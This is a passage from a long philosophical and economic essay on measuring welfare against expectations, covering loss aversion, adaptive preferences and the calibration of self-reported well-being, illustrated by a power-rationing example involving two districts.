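Reck and Seibold apply the model to Germany's Normal Retirement Age, which official letters present as the normal time to stop work. Workers born in 1946 were about thirty times as likely to retire in the month they reached that age, 65, as the pattern at nearby ages would suggest, even though they would have received a larger pension for waiting. Reck and Seibold interpret this as loss aversion about leisure, in which working past the normal age feels like losing part of one's retirement. In the model, raising the age to 66 lowers the reference point because people then regard less leisure as normal.

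They simulated that reform with and without the pension cut that usually comes with it. On average people retired 4.5 months later. The changes in welfare, in euros per worker, were:

| | Loss aversion is a bias (π = 0) | Loss aversion is part of welfare (π = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, no pension cut | +1,280 | +2,391 |
| Workers, with pension cut | −2,379 | −1,268 |
| Workers and public finances together, either way | +7,638 | +8,749 |

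Total welfare rises in every case, but the pension cut makes workers worse off, and the gain to public finances outweighs their loss. Reck and Seibold count each euro equally, whoever receives it, and leave distribution to later research, so workers could reasonably ask whose welfare the reform raises.

For a different policy, whether welfare rises or falls depends on π. Reck and Seibold also simulated a larger bonus for late retirement, set to delay retirement by the same 4.5 months. It raises total welfare by €8,219 per worker if loss aversion is a bias and lowers it by €523 if it isn't. The bonus leaves the reference point at 65, so people who respond to it work longer past that age and experience the extra time as a loss.

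### When lower expectations help

The result about lower reference points holds only under several conditions, one of which is that people are loss averse about only one good. If German workers also have a normal *income* in mind, a later retirement age raises that income, and those who retire early fall further short of it. Reck and Seibold estimate that 13% of the workers who cluster at 65 would otherwise have retired sooner, which suggests some loss aversion about income. Allowing for this cuts the total gain under π = 1 from €8,749 to €2,713. If the share were above 18%, the reform would do harm under π = 1.

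The model also excludes diminishing sensitivity, the idea that each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. And it assumes that people exaggerate losses, not that they discount gains. Either can produce the same behaviour, but if people discount gains, a *higher* reference point is better for them. Finally, a lower reference point helps only if nothing else changes in a way that cancels the benefit. The pension cut shows how easily other changes can cancel it, at least for the workers.

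Taken literally, the simple model implies that Germany should set the retirement age as high as possible. Reck and Seibold don't recommend this. They doubt that workers would accept 80 as a normal age to retire, and in the published paper they claim gains only for "local increases".

Still, the same logic applies to District A. If the operators cut A to 20 hours and its residents still expect 24, their total in the earlier example is 12. If the operators first persuade them to expect 20, their total is 20, even though they get no more electricity. Kőszegi and Rabin required accurate expectations partly because people in such models would otherwise be better off expecting as little as possible. A planner has a similar incentive to lower people's expectations, and an AI system that can influence those expectations would too.

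Whether π should be 1 depends partly on whether losses hurt as much as people expect. Reck and Seibold cite a 2006 study in which people overestimated the pain of losing, which would make loss aversion a forecasting error. They also cite later work suggesting that the pain is real and that people can reduce it by regulating their emotions. Both could be partly right, in which case a hedonist would count only the pain people actually feel, and π would fall between the two values the model allows. The accuracy of the forecast matters less to a desire theorist, who has more reason to ask whether people would still want to avoid the loss if they understood it.

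### Levels and changes together

Some economists have tried to account for both people's losses and how much they have. *Poverty and Welfare Measurement on the Basis of Prospect Theory* (Jäntti, Kanbur and colleagues, 2013) proposes measuring poverty by "equivalent income", the steady income that would leave a person as well off as their actual income does after counting the gain or loss since the previous period. The measure builds on Kőszegi and Rabin's formula but uses past income as the reference point.

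Suppose the poverty line is $90 a week, utility is logarithmic, η = 0.5 and λ = 2. A family whose income has fallen from $120 to $100 has an equivalent income of about $83, so it counts as poor. A family whose income has risen from $60 to $85 has an equivalent income of about $101, so it does not count as poor. Aid based on this measure would go to the family with more money.

Jäntti and colleagues say they take no strong position on whether policy should follow such a measure. They want to explain why economists can report falling poverty while aid workers in the same country see growing distress. If some households rise above the poverty line while others drop below it, the poverty rate may not change, but the losers lose more welfare than the winners gain. Moving money between households with the same income therefore lowers measured welfare even when the total stays fixed. The same property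 also affects transfers from rich to poor. Jäntti and colleagues acknowledge that other economists see a benefit in movement into and out of poverty, because at a given poverty rate, more turnover means that fewer people are poor all the time.

Kobus and colleagues avoid choosing a value for λ. They describe each household by its final income and the change in its income, and they prefer one policy to another only if the first does at least as well under every value function in a broad family. In their main version, losses weigh more than equal gains, extra income matters less to people who have more of it, and a loss is worse for someone poor.

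Kobus and colleagues tested this on a trial in Connecticut in the 1990s, which randomly assigned 4,803 households to one of two welfare programmes. The existing programme was Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC). The other, Jobs First, paid more generously but stopped after a strict time limit. An earlier analysis had found that Jobs First raised incomes on average but left some households worse off. On all six criteria they tested, Kobus and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that Jobs First was the better policy across the whole family of value functions. They never rejected the same hypothesis about AFDC. Jobs First did best among higher-income households with large gains, and it carried a greater risk of small losses.

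They present this as an illustration of the method, and it is weak evidence about Jobs First itself. Failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't prove it. The comparison also uses incomes from before the trial and after the time limit, so it leaves out the years in which Jobs First paid more. Finally, it measures losses against past income. A family that knew about the time limit would have expected its income to fall, so an expectation baseline would count less of that fall as a loss.

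One of their alternative criteria follows the psychology closely, and it can lead a planner to concentrate losses on as few people as possible, because it assumes that each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Such a planner would black out one street for a week rather than a whole district for an hour. Prospect theory may describe how people choose between gambles for themselves, but that doesn't justify imposing all the losses on one street.

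### Plans, pain and promises

Disrupted plans are a good reason to care about what people expect. A clinic in District A that stores vaccines in an ordinary fridge may lose its stock in a four-hour power cut, while a clinic in B will have bought a generator or never stocked vaccines. But spoiled vaccines are an ordinary loss, which belongs in *u*(*c*). A planner who counts the vaccines and then multiplies the whole loss by λ because it was unexpected may be counting the same damage twice. Counting the effects of people's plans directly also includes costs to B that are missed when losses are measured against its low expectations, such as the price of the generator.

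The pain of losing something is a separate harm, and it should count if it's real. But expectations change. If A's residents come to regard 20 hours as normal, the extra weight given to their loss should shrink as the pain does. B's residents would still have half as much power as before for as long as the cut lasted.

People can also have a right to rely on what they expect. A worker who has paid pension contributions for forty years on stated terms has a complaint when the terms change, even if she can afford it. Her complaint comes from the promise, not merely from her expecting the money. A factory owner may fully expect to go on dumping waste in a river, and may have built the whole business around it, without having any claim to continue. Kobus and colleagues mention another moral reason for giving losses extra weight, the medical maxim "first, do no harm". That is a reason to be careful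 about causing losses, but not a reason to measure them against expectations.

But people who have more usually expect more, so a rule that gives extra weight to disappointed expectations will tend to protect whoever is already ahead. This bias can also grow over time. Each cut to District B leads its residents to expect less, which makes the next cut seem less harmful. Kobus and colleagues warn that a policy chosen only for its effects on gains and losses may perpetuate inequality, so they also include final incomes in the comparison.

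Keeping the level in the formula limits the damage, because expectations then only add extra weight to a loss. With an overall ratio of about 2, A's disappointment can outweigh B's need only if the hours B would lose are worth less than twice as much as the hours A would lose. B has so few hours that they are probably worth more than twice as much. If so, the operators should cut A's hours, after giving the clinic enough notice to move its vaccines.

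## Do low expectations show that people lose less?

The grid's operators might still object that District B's residents don't seem to mind outages, since they rarely complain about them. They might add that a planner who respects people's wishes shouldn't insist that the residents are worse off than they think. If the residents have learned to want less electricity, perhaps they lose less when it goes off.

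Philosophers have debated this kind of reasoning since the early 1980s under the name "adaptive preferences." Many reject it, but for different reasons, which don't all support the same baseline.

### From the fox to the widows

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians, who judge policies by the total welfare they produce. If welfare means getting what you want, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion of them is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

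Elster calls a preference adaptive when it changes without the person choosing or noticing the change, as the fox's does. When someone deliberately learns to like what they can get, Elster calls it character planning, which he regards as compatible with autonomy.

The economist Amartya Sen extended the idea to people who have gone without all their lives. His best-known example is a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Only 2.5% of the widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. *Women and Human Development* (Nussbaum, 2000) gives the widowers' figure as 45.6%, and *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) gives it as 48.5%. Yet the widows were more deprived in both health and nutrition, so anyone who measured need by dissatisfaction would have wrongly given the widowers priority.

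Nussbaum develops the argument through the lives of women in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they hadn't thought of themselves as malnourished or seen their lack of electricity as bad. Afterwards they petitioned the local government for water and electricity.

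The argument that emerges from these cases runs roughly as follows:

1. If people's welfare depends only on whether they get what they want, they lose nothing by going without things they don't want.
2. People who have gone without something for long enough often stop wanting it.
3. So, on this view, they lose nothing by continuing to go without it.
4. But they do lose something important, such as health, safety or enough to eat.
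5. So either welfare doesn't depend only on getting what one wants, or welfare is the wrong guide to who should get what.

Much of the dispute about this argument comes from the word "adaptive". Calling a preference adaptive can mean that satisfying it does nothing for the person's welfare, that it isn't autonomous, or, more modestly, that it is poor evidence of what the person would choose with better options. One of these complaints can apply without the others. For example, a prisoner who takes up chess because there is nothing else to do may enjoy it and come to think of himself as a chess player, yet drop the game at once for an afternoon outside.

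### Does getting what they want make them better off?

It is tempting to say that satisfying an adaptive preference does a person no good. But one of Nussbaum's own cases suggests otherwise. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, ranks the possibilities as Vasanti would have, from best to worst:

- a home and no beatings
- a home and occasional beatings
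- no beatings, but no home either

Vasanti believed that she would have nowhere to live if she left the home where she was beaten. If she had been right, an official who overrode her wish to stay, on the ground that oppression had distorted it, would have made her homeless. That would have been worse for her than staying, though she was badly off either way. In the end, her family took her back, contrary to custom, and she left.

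Some of Sen's widows may also have judged their interests well. Begon, drawing on the philosopher Serene Khader, points out that a widow might go hungry so her children can eat, because she cares more about them than about herself or because she'll need them to look after her later.

Dismissing people's satisfaction as adaptation can go badly wrong in the case of disability. Many disabled people say they value their lives as they are, and others often suspect that they have merely adapted. Elizabeth Barnes responds to this suspicion in *The Minority Body*. She finds in Sen and Nussbaum a definition that counts a preference as adaptive if it arose from limited options and is for something suboptimal. Applying this definition to a deaf person who is glad to be deaf requires assuming that being deaf is suboptimal, but her testimony is evidence about whether it is. Barnes thinks a disability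 can be good, bad or indifferent for someone, depending on what else is going on in their life.

Begon notes that Nussbaum's method can look similarly circular. People with reliable preferences are supposed to help decide what everyone needs, but their preferences count as reliable only if they value the right things. Begon still thinks Barnes overstates the problem, because a theory of justice can set aside some disabled people's preferences without calling anyone irrational, and it needn't set aside all of them.

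Disbelieving people who say they are content does not always help them. A planner who disbelieves District B's residents will send them more electricity, but one who disbelieves disabled patients may decide that their lives are worth less to them than they claim and give them lower priority for a scarce treatment.

The answer can also depend on when in a person's life one asks. The orphaned monk from the first section may now be better off in the monastery than anywhere else, although a different upbringing might have been better for him as a child. Similarly, an elderly woman in B who has arranged her evenings around the dark might gain little from longer hours, but her granddaughter hasn't adapted yet. If a planner sets the district's baseline by surveying its adults, the granddaughter will grow up under it and probably come to share their view.

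### Is the preference really theirs?

Elster objects that the fox's preference isn't autonomous, because it formed without the fox's control or awareness. Nussbaum thinks this test rules out too many preferences. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, Nussbaum gave up her wish to be the best opera singer in the world, and a man who is five feet four is probably wise to give up on professional basketball. People make such adjustments without planning them, and are often better off for it. Nussbaum argues that Elster would need an account of what people have a right to in order to explain why Jayamma's acceptance of unequal pay is worse than these adjustments.

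One could instead ask whether the person would stand by the preference after learning where it came from. A man who started walking to work because he couldn't afford a car may be glad that he did. The fox who decided the grapes were sour because he couldn't reach them presumably wouldn't stand by that view. Many ordinary adjustments pass this test, but it is hard to answer for someone who has never seen the alternative.

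Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), rejects the view that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy, partly because it would recommend objectionable ways of changing their minds. That view is also of limited use for measuring harm, because hunger harms people even though hardly anyone comes to dislike it through careful reflection.

Dale Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. Dorsey takes no position on whether the examples are problematic. Eftekhari's *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) replies with an account on which some adaptive preferences are irrational. Dorsey seems right about Jayamma's wages, at least. The kiln's treatment of her would be just as unfair if she had never cared about money.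 Where a preference came from still matters, though, for deciding how much to infer from it.

### What would they choose?

Baber agrees with Nussbaum that poor women in India would be better off with clean water and better jobs, whether or not they yearn for them. But Baber thinks a preference theory of welfare explains this if one doesn't confuse preferring with desiring.

Baber thinks Nussbaum uses "desire" to mean craving something and feeling frustrated without it. To prefer one thing to another is to be disposed to choose it, given all the relevant information. Baber, as a dieter, has stopped craving cheese and walks past the cheese counter out of habit, but would still choose cheese over tofu if it weren't fattening. Baber therefore rejects the argument's second premise, at least for preferences, because people who can't get something may well stop craving it but seldom stop preferring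 it. So they are badly off by the standard of their own preferences, and showing this doesn't require a list of objective goods.

A household in District B might rank its prospects like this:

- 24 hours of power, without frustration
- 8 hours, without frustration
- 8 hours, with frustration

If 24 hours aren't available, the household is better off being content with 8. Its contentment is a reason to think that it has avoided the worst of these outcomes, but not that it is indifferent between 8 hours and 24.

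An expectation is even weaker evidence, because it is only a belief about what will happen. B's residents may expect 4 hours of electricity a day while wanting all 24, so a survey of their expectations shows how reliable the grid is rather than what electricity is worth to them.

Baber's best evidence is what people do when a better option becomes available. The fox jumps for the grapes once he can reach them. Vasanti left, and the women in Andhra Pradesh demanded clean water. Baber contrasts these women with the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One of the hostages, Kristin Ehnmark, phoned the prime minister and begged to leave with her captors. Her preferences really had changed, but Baber thinks this is rare among both poor women and hostages.

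Baber counts learning about other moral codes as information, which makes the theory hard to test. In Nigeria, the share of women who said that a husband could be justified in beating his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suggests that many of the women had been reporting the local rules, and that education and wealth later showed women like them that the rules could be different. That's possible, but a real change in preferences would have produced the same figures. Nussbaum thinks that women like Jayamma had to learn that their situation was bad and that they had a right to a better one. Baber finds this "patronizing and insulting", and objects that Nussbaum never discussed rights with the women.

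The operators in the power shortage don't need to know whether B's residents have stopped wanting more power or only stopped hoping for it. In either case, the residents' silence is weak evidence that a cut would do them little harm.

Deprivation sometimes makes a want stronger, though, so a planner can't assume that deprived people want more than they say. Nussbaum discusses an example that the philosopher Richard Brandt found in a newspaper advice column, about a wealthy man who ate stale bread and bought second-hand clothes to save for his old age. The man had grown up fatherless during the Depression, and Brandt thought that this early poverty had exaggerated his desire for money. Nussbaum replies that nobody can call the desire exaggerated without some view of how much money is worth wanting, so Brandt's supposedly value-free method depends on a value judgment.

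Scholars also disagree about how common adaptation is. Ingrid Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study of British people born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. But Robeyns also cites David Clark, who found only limited support for the adaptation argument in development studies. Statistics like Burchardt's can show that aspirations vary with class, caste or gender, but Robeyns warns that analysts can't always work out from them how to remove the effect.

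### Asking the people concerned

Khader instead treats a suspicious preference as a reason to talk to people. On her definition, which Robeyns sets out, a preference is adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we don't think she would have acquired it in good ones. The word "basic" matters because people from different cultures agree more about the rudiments of a good life than about the rest of it.

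Outsiders who apply this definition can easily see adaptation where there is none, and Khader describes three ways this happens. They may mistake an external constraint for a state of mind. If B's residents don't buy freezers, it may be because food would spoil during outages, not because they place little value on frozen food. Outsiders may also overlook a trade-off, such as when residents vote against a new power line because the higher bills would leave them unable to pay their children's school fees. Or they may fail to recognise flourishing in an unfamiliar culture or class.

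Someone who suspects that a group's preferences are adaptive should therefore first work with the group to find out how those preferences affect their basic flourishing. If the suspicion holds up, they and the group then work out a strategy for change. Robeyns points to Ina Conradie's similar project with women in a South African township. In District B, this might mean telling residents how much power the grid could supply and what it would cost them, and then asking what they want. They might still ask for less than 24 hours. After such a discussion, their answer would deserve far more weight than their current expectations do.

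Baber is scathing about programmes that try to raise poor people's consciousness, and would rather give them money and public goods such as reliable electricity. That is a fair complaint about programmes designed to fix people's attitudes, but it has less force against consultation, which also lets residents tell a planner that the problem is the substation rather than their attitudes. Operators can't run a series of neighbourhood meetings in the middle of a shortage, so they would have to hold them in advance, and until they do, they need a provisional figure for B.

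### What should replace low expectations?

Begon distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to someone's interests from those that are a poor guide to what they are owed. The widow who goes hungry for her children may know exactly what is best for her in her circumstances, but that doesn't mean a health service should treat the widowers first. Likewise, a resident of B may be right that she can manage on 4 hours, but the operators would still need a reason to take the other 4 from her rather than from somebody in A. They can reject her low expectations as a guide to what she is owed without claiming that she is confused about her own life.

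It does require giving up strict welfarism, at least if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, because a welfarist bases what people are owed on their interests. Sen would accept that, since he thinks a person's inability to get enough food matters in itself, not only because it makes them dissatisfied. A hedonist can't say this and has to count B's loss as smaller if the residents suffer less. Whether they do depends on how far people actually get used to hardship.

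But the operators can have good reason to reject the figure of 4 hours and still have no reason to adopt any particular alternative. Suppose they set each district's baseline at what its residents would prefer. Baber points out that preference rankings have no natural top, so nearly everyone would prefer more of nearly everything, and both districts would presumably choose 24 hours. A cut would then leave either district 4 hours further below its baseline, and the operators would again have to toss a coin. They would get the same tie if they raised B's baseline to the 12-hour standard and left A's at the 24 hours its residents are used to.

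High expectations distort the comparison too. Nussbaum remarks that privileged people get used to being pampered and may feel unusually discontented when the person who pampered them is gone. This could apply to Sen's widowers, some of whom had presumably lost the person who cooked for them and nursed them. The men's high expectations may therefore explain part of the gap between their complaints and the widows'. Philosophers call the general problem *expensive tastes*. If one household is comfortable with a fan and another is miserable unless the whole house is at 20°C, a planner who tries to make them equally satisfied will send more electricity to the second.

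Correcting for both kinds of distortion changes the result:

| Baseline | Cost of cutting A | Cost of cutting B | Whom to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| What residents expect (A: 24, B: 4) | 4 hours | 0 hours | B |
| B's low expectations corrected (A: 24, B: 12) | 4 hours | 4 hours | Tie |
| What everyone would prefer (A: 24, B: 24) | 4 hours | 4 hours | Tie |
| High and low expectations both corrected (A: 12, B: 12) | 0 hours | 4 hours | A |

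So even if a planner accepts everything Sen and Nussbaum say about deprivation, that alone gives no reason to spare B in this calculation. The operators also need an argument for disregarding what A's residents are used to.

It may be fair to hold people responsible for expensive tastes they chose, such as a cultivated taste for vintage champagne. But most residents of A and B didn't choose whether to grow up with constant electricity, and both groups adapted to what they had. If adaptation alone disqualified a preference, it would disqualify the preferences of both groups, which is some support for Dorsey's view that adaptation isn't the real issue. Expensive needs also differ from expensive tastes. A resident of A who depends on a home ventilator requires power around the clock, and a planner who treated this as a taste could kill him.

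The districts differ in how much each can still do with the power it has left. Nussbaum would judge this with a list of capabilities and a minimum level of each for everyone. Baber objects that such a list gives no rule for dividing resources when there isn't enough to bring everyone up to the minimum, but concedes that a preference theory doesn't give one either. Supporters of a preference theory have to add a principle of distribution. One that Baber mentions is to judge a society by how its worst-off member fares. On that principle the operators would cut A, assuming that B's residents are worse off to begin with, and the 4 hours B's residents had learned to expect would not affect the decision.

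## How far do people's reports of their own welfare adapt?

The survey behind Sen's comparison of Bengali widows and widowers took place only once, so it can't show whether any of the widows had ever complained more. Researchers need independent measurements or repeated interviews with the same people to find out whether people's feelings adapt to hardship or only their reports do.

### Illness in Kerala and Bihar

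Sen made a similar comparison between whole Indian states. Kerala had the country's highest literacy and longevity but also the most reported illness, while Bihar had poor schools and clinics and very little reported illness. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) quotes Sen's 2002 explanation that people with schooling and access to doctors learn to recognise treatable conditions, while people without them take the same conditions to be natural. Judging health by these reports would rank Bihar above the United States, because, as Sen added, Americans report even more illness than Keralans, disease by disease.

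The gap persisted in 2018, when 294 of every 1,000 people in Kerala reported an illness, compared with 79 in India as a whole, according to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*. Some of the difference is probably real, because Keralans live longer and older people are ill more often.

Less educated Indians report more illness than educated ones, although Sen's explanation seems to predict that they would report less. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a 2009 analysis by S. V. Subramanian and others, in which the odds of reporting a sickness in the previous fifteen days were about 2.5 times as high for people with no schooling as for people educated beyond secondary school. Srinivasan and colleagues' own analysis of a 2014 survey also found more reported illness among people of lower social and economic status. Within Kerala, though, an earlier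 study found that people in the highest-spending group were 41% more likely to report an illness than those in the lowest.

Poor people can report more illness than rich people and still leave out most of what is wrong with them. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's answers with diagnostic tests on the same individuals and found that the answers substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?* cites earlier work in which the gap between rich and poor was wider for malnutrition and mortality than for self-rated health. So reports may often rank rich and poor correctly but understate the gap between them.

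Expectations also vary by place. Chen and Mahal (2010, *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*) compared older Indians' ratings of their health with objective indicators of disability and illness, and found that region significantly affected how women perceived their health.

### Following the same people

Hypertension often has no symptoms, so some people don't report it because they don't know they have it. Adaptation in the stricter sense means that a misfortune stops making people feel worse. Panel studies, which interview the same people year after year, can test this by comparing their answers before and after the misfortune.

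People's reports of their own welfare show little adaptation to poverty. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, followed almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, and fell more the deeper their poverty. It showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor. No particular cause of becoming poor explained this lack of adaptation.

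Unemployment also has a lasting effect on how satisfied people say they are. A 2004 study by the psychologist Richard Lucas and three co-authors used fifteen years of data on more than 24,000 Germans. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied and then partly recovered, but on average they did not return to their earlier level even after finding work again.

The evidence on disability is less consistent. In 2007, Lucas found moderate to large drops in well-being in German and British panel data, with little recovery over the following years. In 2008, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, also using British data, estimated that people recovered 30% to 50% of the initial loss, depending on how severe the disability was. Neither result supports the idea that people adapt fully to any circumstance.

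Everyone in these comparisons had once been better off, so their reports are a better guide to how District A's residents would react to a power cut than to how District B's residents feel after years of outages, though four hours without power is less serious than losing a job. For someone who has been poor since birth, a panel study has no better-off period to use as a comparison.

### Patients and the public

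Health economists rate health states on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). In 1978, David Sackett and George Torrance found that members of the public rated life on kidney dialysis at about 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56.

One explanation is that patients adapt and healthy people fail to foresee it. In a 2005 study, Jason Riis and colleagues asked dialysis patients and healthy people to record their moods on handheld computers for a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although the healthy people expected dialysis to make people less happy. This is some of the best evidence for adaptation, because reporting a current mood is easier than summing up a life. But patients can be in a good mood and still badly want a working kidney, which mood reports don't measure.

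Using the public's lower rating of life on dialysis favours patients when the question is whether to fund a cure, but not when it is whether to keep them alive on dialysis for another year. A year of restored health is worth 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 by the public's rating and 0.44 by the patients' own. Another year on dialysis is worth only 0.39 by the public's rating and 0.56 by the patients'. An AI system that ranked treatments could therefore harm the same patients with either set of ratings, depending on which treatment they needed.

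### Rich countries and poor ones

Average life satisfaction differs widely between countries, which it wouldn't if people adapted completely to their circumstances. In the Gallup World Poll, people place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. In the 2025 *World Happiness Report*, which averages three years of answers, Finland scored 7.7 and Afghanistan 1.4.

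War and repression account for some of that gap, but income matters across the whole range. In 2008 the economist Angus Deaton, using the same poll in 132 countries, found that each doubling of national income went with a roughly constant rise in life satisfaction. Income doesn't explain every difference, since Costa Rica and Mexico both ranked above the United States in 2025. Still, people in poor countries report lower life satisfaction on average, so a planner can't assume that they have become content with what they have.

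The ladder question may exaggerate the differences in how people's lives feel from day to day. An Afghan farmer may put himself on a low rung partly because he knows how people live in Europe, regardless of how he felt that morning. It is therefore harder to rule out that people's feelings adapt completely than that their judgments do.

### Two people who both answer six

Suppose a resident of District A and a resident of District B both rate their satisfaction with life at 6 out of 10. They may be equally satisfied, or B's resident may give a 6 to a life that A's resident would rate a 4. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), an Oxford working paper, lists this possibility among the main reasons for scepticism about such scales, along with the worry that the same person may mean different things by a 6 from year to year.

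Anchoring vignettes are one way to separate the two possibilities. Researchers describe an imaginary person, such as a woman who has enough to eat but carries her water half a mile, and ask everyone to rate her satisfaction on the same scale. Suppose B's resident gives her a 7 and A's resident gives her a 4. Since both residents rated themselves a 6, B's resident ranks herself below the woman and A's resident ranks himself above her, so B's resident appears to be worse off.

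That inference assumes that both residents picture the same woman and that each uses the scale for her as they do for themselves. Deaton and others doubt the first assumption, because people may differ in their sympathy for her or fill in missing details from their own lives. B's resident may also give the woman a 7 because she really thinks that someone living that way would feel fine, as she does herself. Treating this high rating as a quirk of scale use would then erase the adaptation the researchers were trying to detect.

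Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, added questions that have nothing to do with anyone's life, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone sees the same circle, so consistent differences between people's answers reveal how they use the scale. In their data, each person's answers were close to a straight-line transformation of everyone else's:

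report = shift + stretch × common score.

The shift captures a tendency to give high or low numbers, and the stretch captures how much of the scale a person uses. With invented answers from the two residents, the correction works like this:

| | Average respondent | A's resident | B's resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter circle | 40 | 40 | 56 |
| Darker circle | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Own life satisfaction, as reported | – | 60 | 60 |
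| Own life satisfaction, corrected | – | 60 | 48 |

A's resident uses the scale as the average person does. B's resident rates the circles 20 points apart instead of 40, so her stretch is 0.5. Her shift is 56 − (0.5 × 40) = 36, and her report of 60 becomes (60 − 36) / 0.5 = 48. If a power cut then lowers both residents' reports by 5 points, she has lost 10 points on the common scale and A's resident has lost 5. The correction can also raise her score. If she had reported 80, it would have become 88.

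Benjamin and colleagues measured and corrected for differences in how 3,358 online workers used response scales. The differences were large, and about three fifths of them carried over from one kind of question to another. Correcting for them and for random error reduced the spread in reported well-being between people by more than half. The correction hardly changed the relationship between life satisfaction and traits such as age and income, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. The researchers attribute this to people agreeing fairly well about what counts as a 70, which is near the average answer for life satisfaction, and much less about what counts as a 55.

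The method assumes that people use the rating scale the same way for circles as for their own lives. If people in a village have their own idea of what a "10" life is, having them rate more circles won't reveal it. Estimates for any one person are also biased and noisy when there are only a few calibration questions, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages and other statistics for groups. An AI system couldn't safely correct for someone's age or sex instead of asking the questions, because scale use varied a great deal within such groups.

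Two specialists, Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, reviewed the work in The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), an interim evaluation published before a revised version of the paper. Both rated the work 95 overall. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, Kaiser adds that the method needs testing on more diverse and reliable samples. Online workers live in very different circumstances from widows in Bengal.

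A person's use of a scale can also change over time, which is a problem for panel studies. Suppose someone loses a leg and feels no better two years later, but now uses 7 to mean a good day for an amputee. Their reports will show a recovery that didn't happen. Such changes can also hide gains. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation*, a forum post, gives a hypothetical example in which people's satisfaction rises from 5 to 5.5 after they receive aid, but they later say that their old 5 was really a 3. By that measure they gained 2.5 points, five times the original estimate. However, the calculation relies on their memories, and researchers often attribute such revisions to faulty recall or to people's wish to believe that their efforts paid off.

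If people in poverty had come to give higher ratings to the same feelings, their answers would have recovered even if their feelings hadn't. Clark and colleagues saw little recovery in the answers, so their result is harder to attribute to this kind of drift than a finding of adaptation would have been.

### When the neighbours gain

People may also judge their lives by what those around them have. If so, helping one household could lower another's satisfaction, and an AI system that counted every such drop as a harm would find harm in much poverty relief.

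Between 2011 and 2013, the charity GiveDirectly gave at least $404, adjusted for local prices, to randomly chosen poor households in western Kenya. In *Your Gain Is My Pain* (2015), Johannes Haushofer, James Reisinger and Jeremy Shapiro found that people became much less satisfied with their lives when their neighbours grew wealthier, most of all if they had received nothing themselves. This drop in satisfaction was larger than the increase people got from their own transfers.

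Later evidence is more reassuring. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers in Kenya* (Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues, 2018) describes a much larger trial that randomised whole villages. Every household in a chosen village that met a poverty test received about $1,000, so poor households weren't left out while equally poor neighbours in the same village were paid. In 2022, the team reported that households that received no money also spent more, because recipients bought things from them. A pooled analysis of 37 studies of cash transfers in poorer countries, covering 112,245 people, found a modest improvement in recipients' well-being after an average of two years, and no significant evidence of harm to non-recipients' well-being.

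People may respond to their neighbours' consumption with empathy rather than envy. In Tanzania, the economist Ada Ferrer-i-Carbonell found that people with strong ties to their community were *more* satisfied when close neighbours consumed more. She found evidence that neighbours' consumption lowered satisfaction only among people with weaker ties.

### Inferring harm from complaints

An AI system usually has less evidence than these researchers did. It may have complaints, chat messages or star ratings, but no circles to calibrate them and no record of what the same people wrote five years earlier. A sharp drop in one person's reported welfare after a power cut is good evidence that the cut hurt them. If their reported welfare doesn't drop, they may be unharmed, may have expected nothing better, or may not yet know about the damage.

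Comparing the size of two people's losses is harder still. The Happier Lives Institute, which has piloted a study of how far researchers can trust well-being reports, lists linearity (whether each point on the scale represents the same amount of well-being) as a separate problem from comparability. Even for one person, a fall from 4 to 3 may not be the same loss as a fall from 8 to 7. A system that adds up points lost across both districts treats every one-point fall as the same loss, wherever it occurs on the scale and in whichever district.

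If an AI allocated new clinics in proportion to the illness people reported, Kerala would get 3.7 times as many per head as India as a whole, based on the 2018 figures. Blood-pressure readings and death rates would be a better guide to where people need doctors. For headaches and nausea, the AI would still have to rely on what people report, because patients have these symptoms only if they feel them.

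## Can one absolute standard serve every population?

An absolute standard of welfare would apply one threshold to people's lives as a whole, whichever population they belong to. Anyone below it would count as badly off, including people who have never known anything better and have stopped complaining. Doctors in Kerala and Bihar can similarly use the same agreed blood-pressure cut-off for treatment, commonly 140/90, however well or ill their patients feel. But no instrument measures how well a life is going, so someone has to decide what the standard covers and where to set the threshold.

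### Needs, capabilities and thresholds

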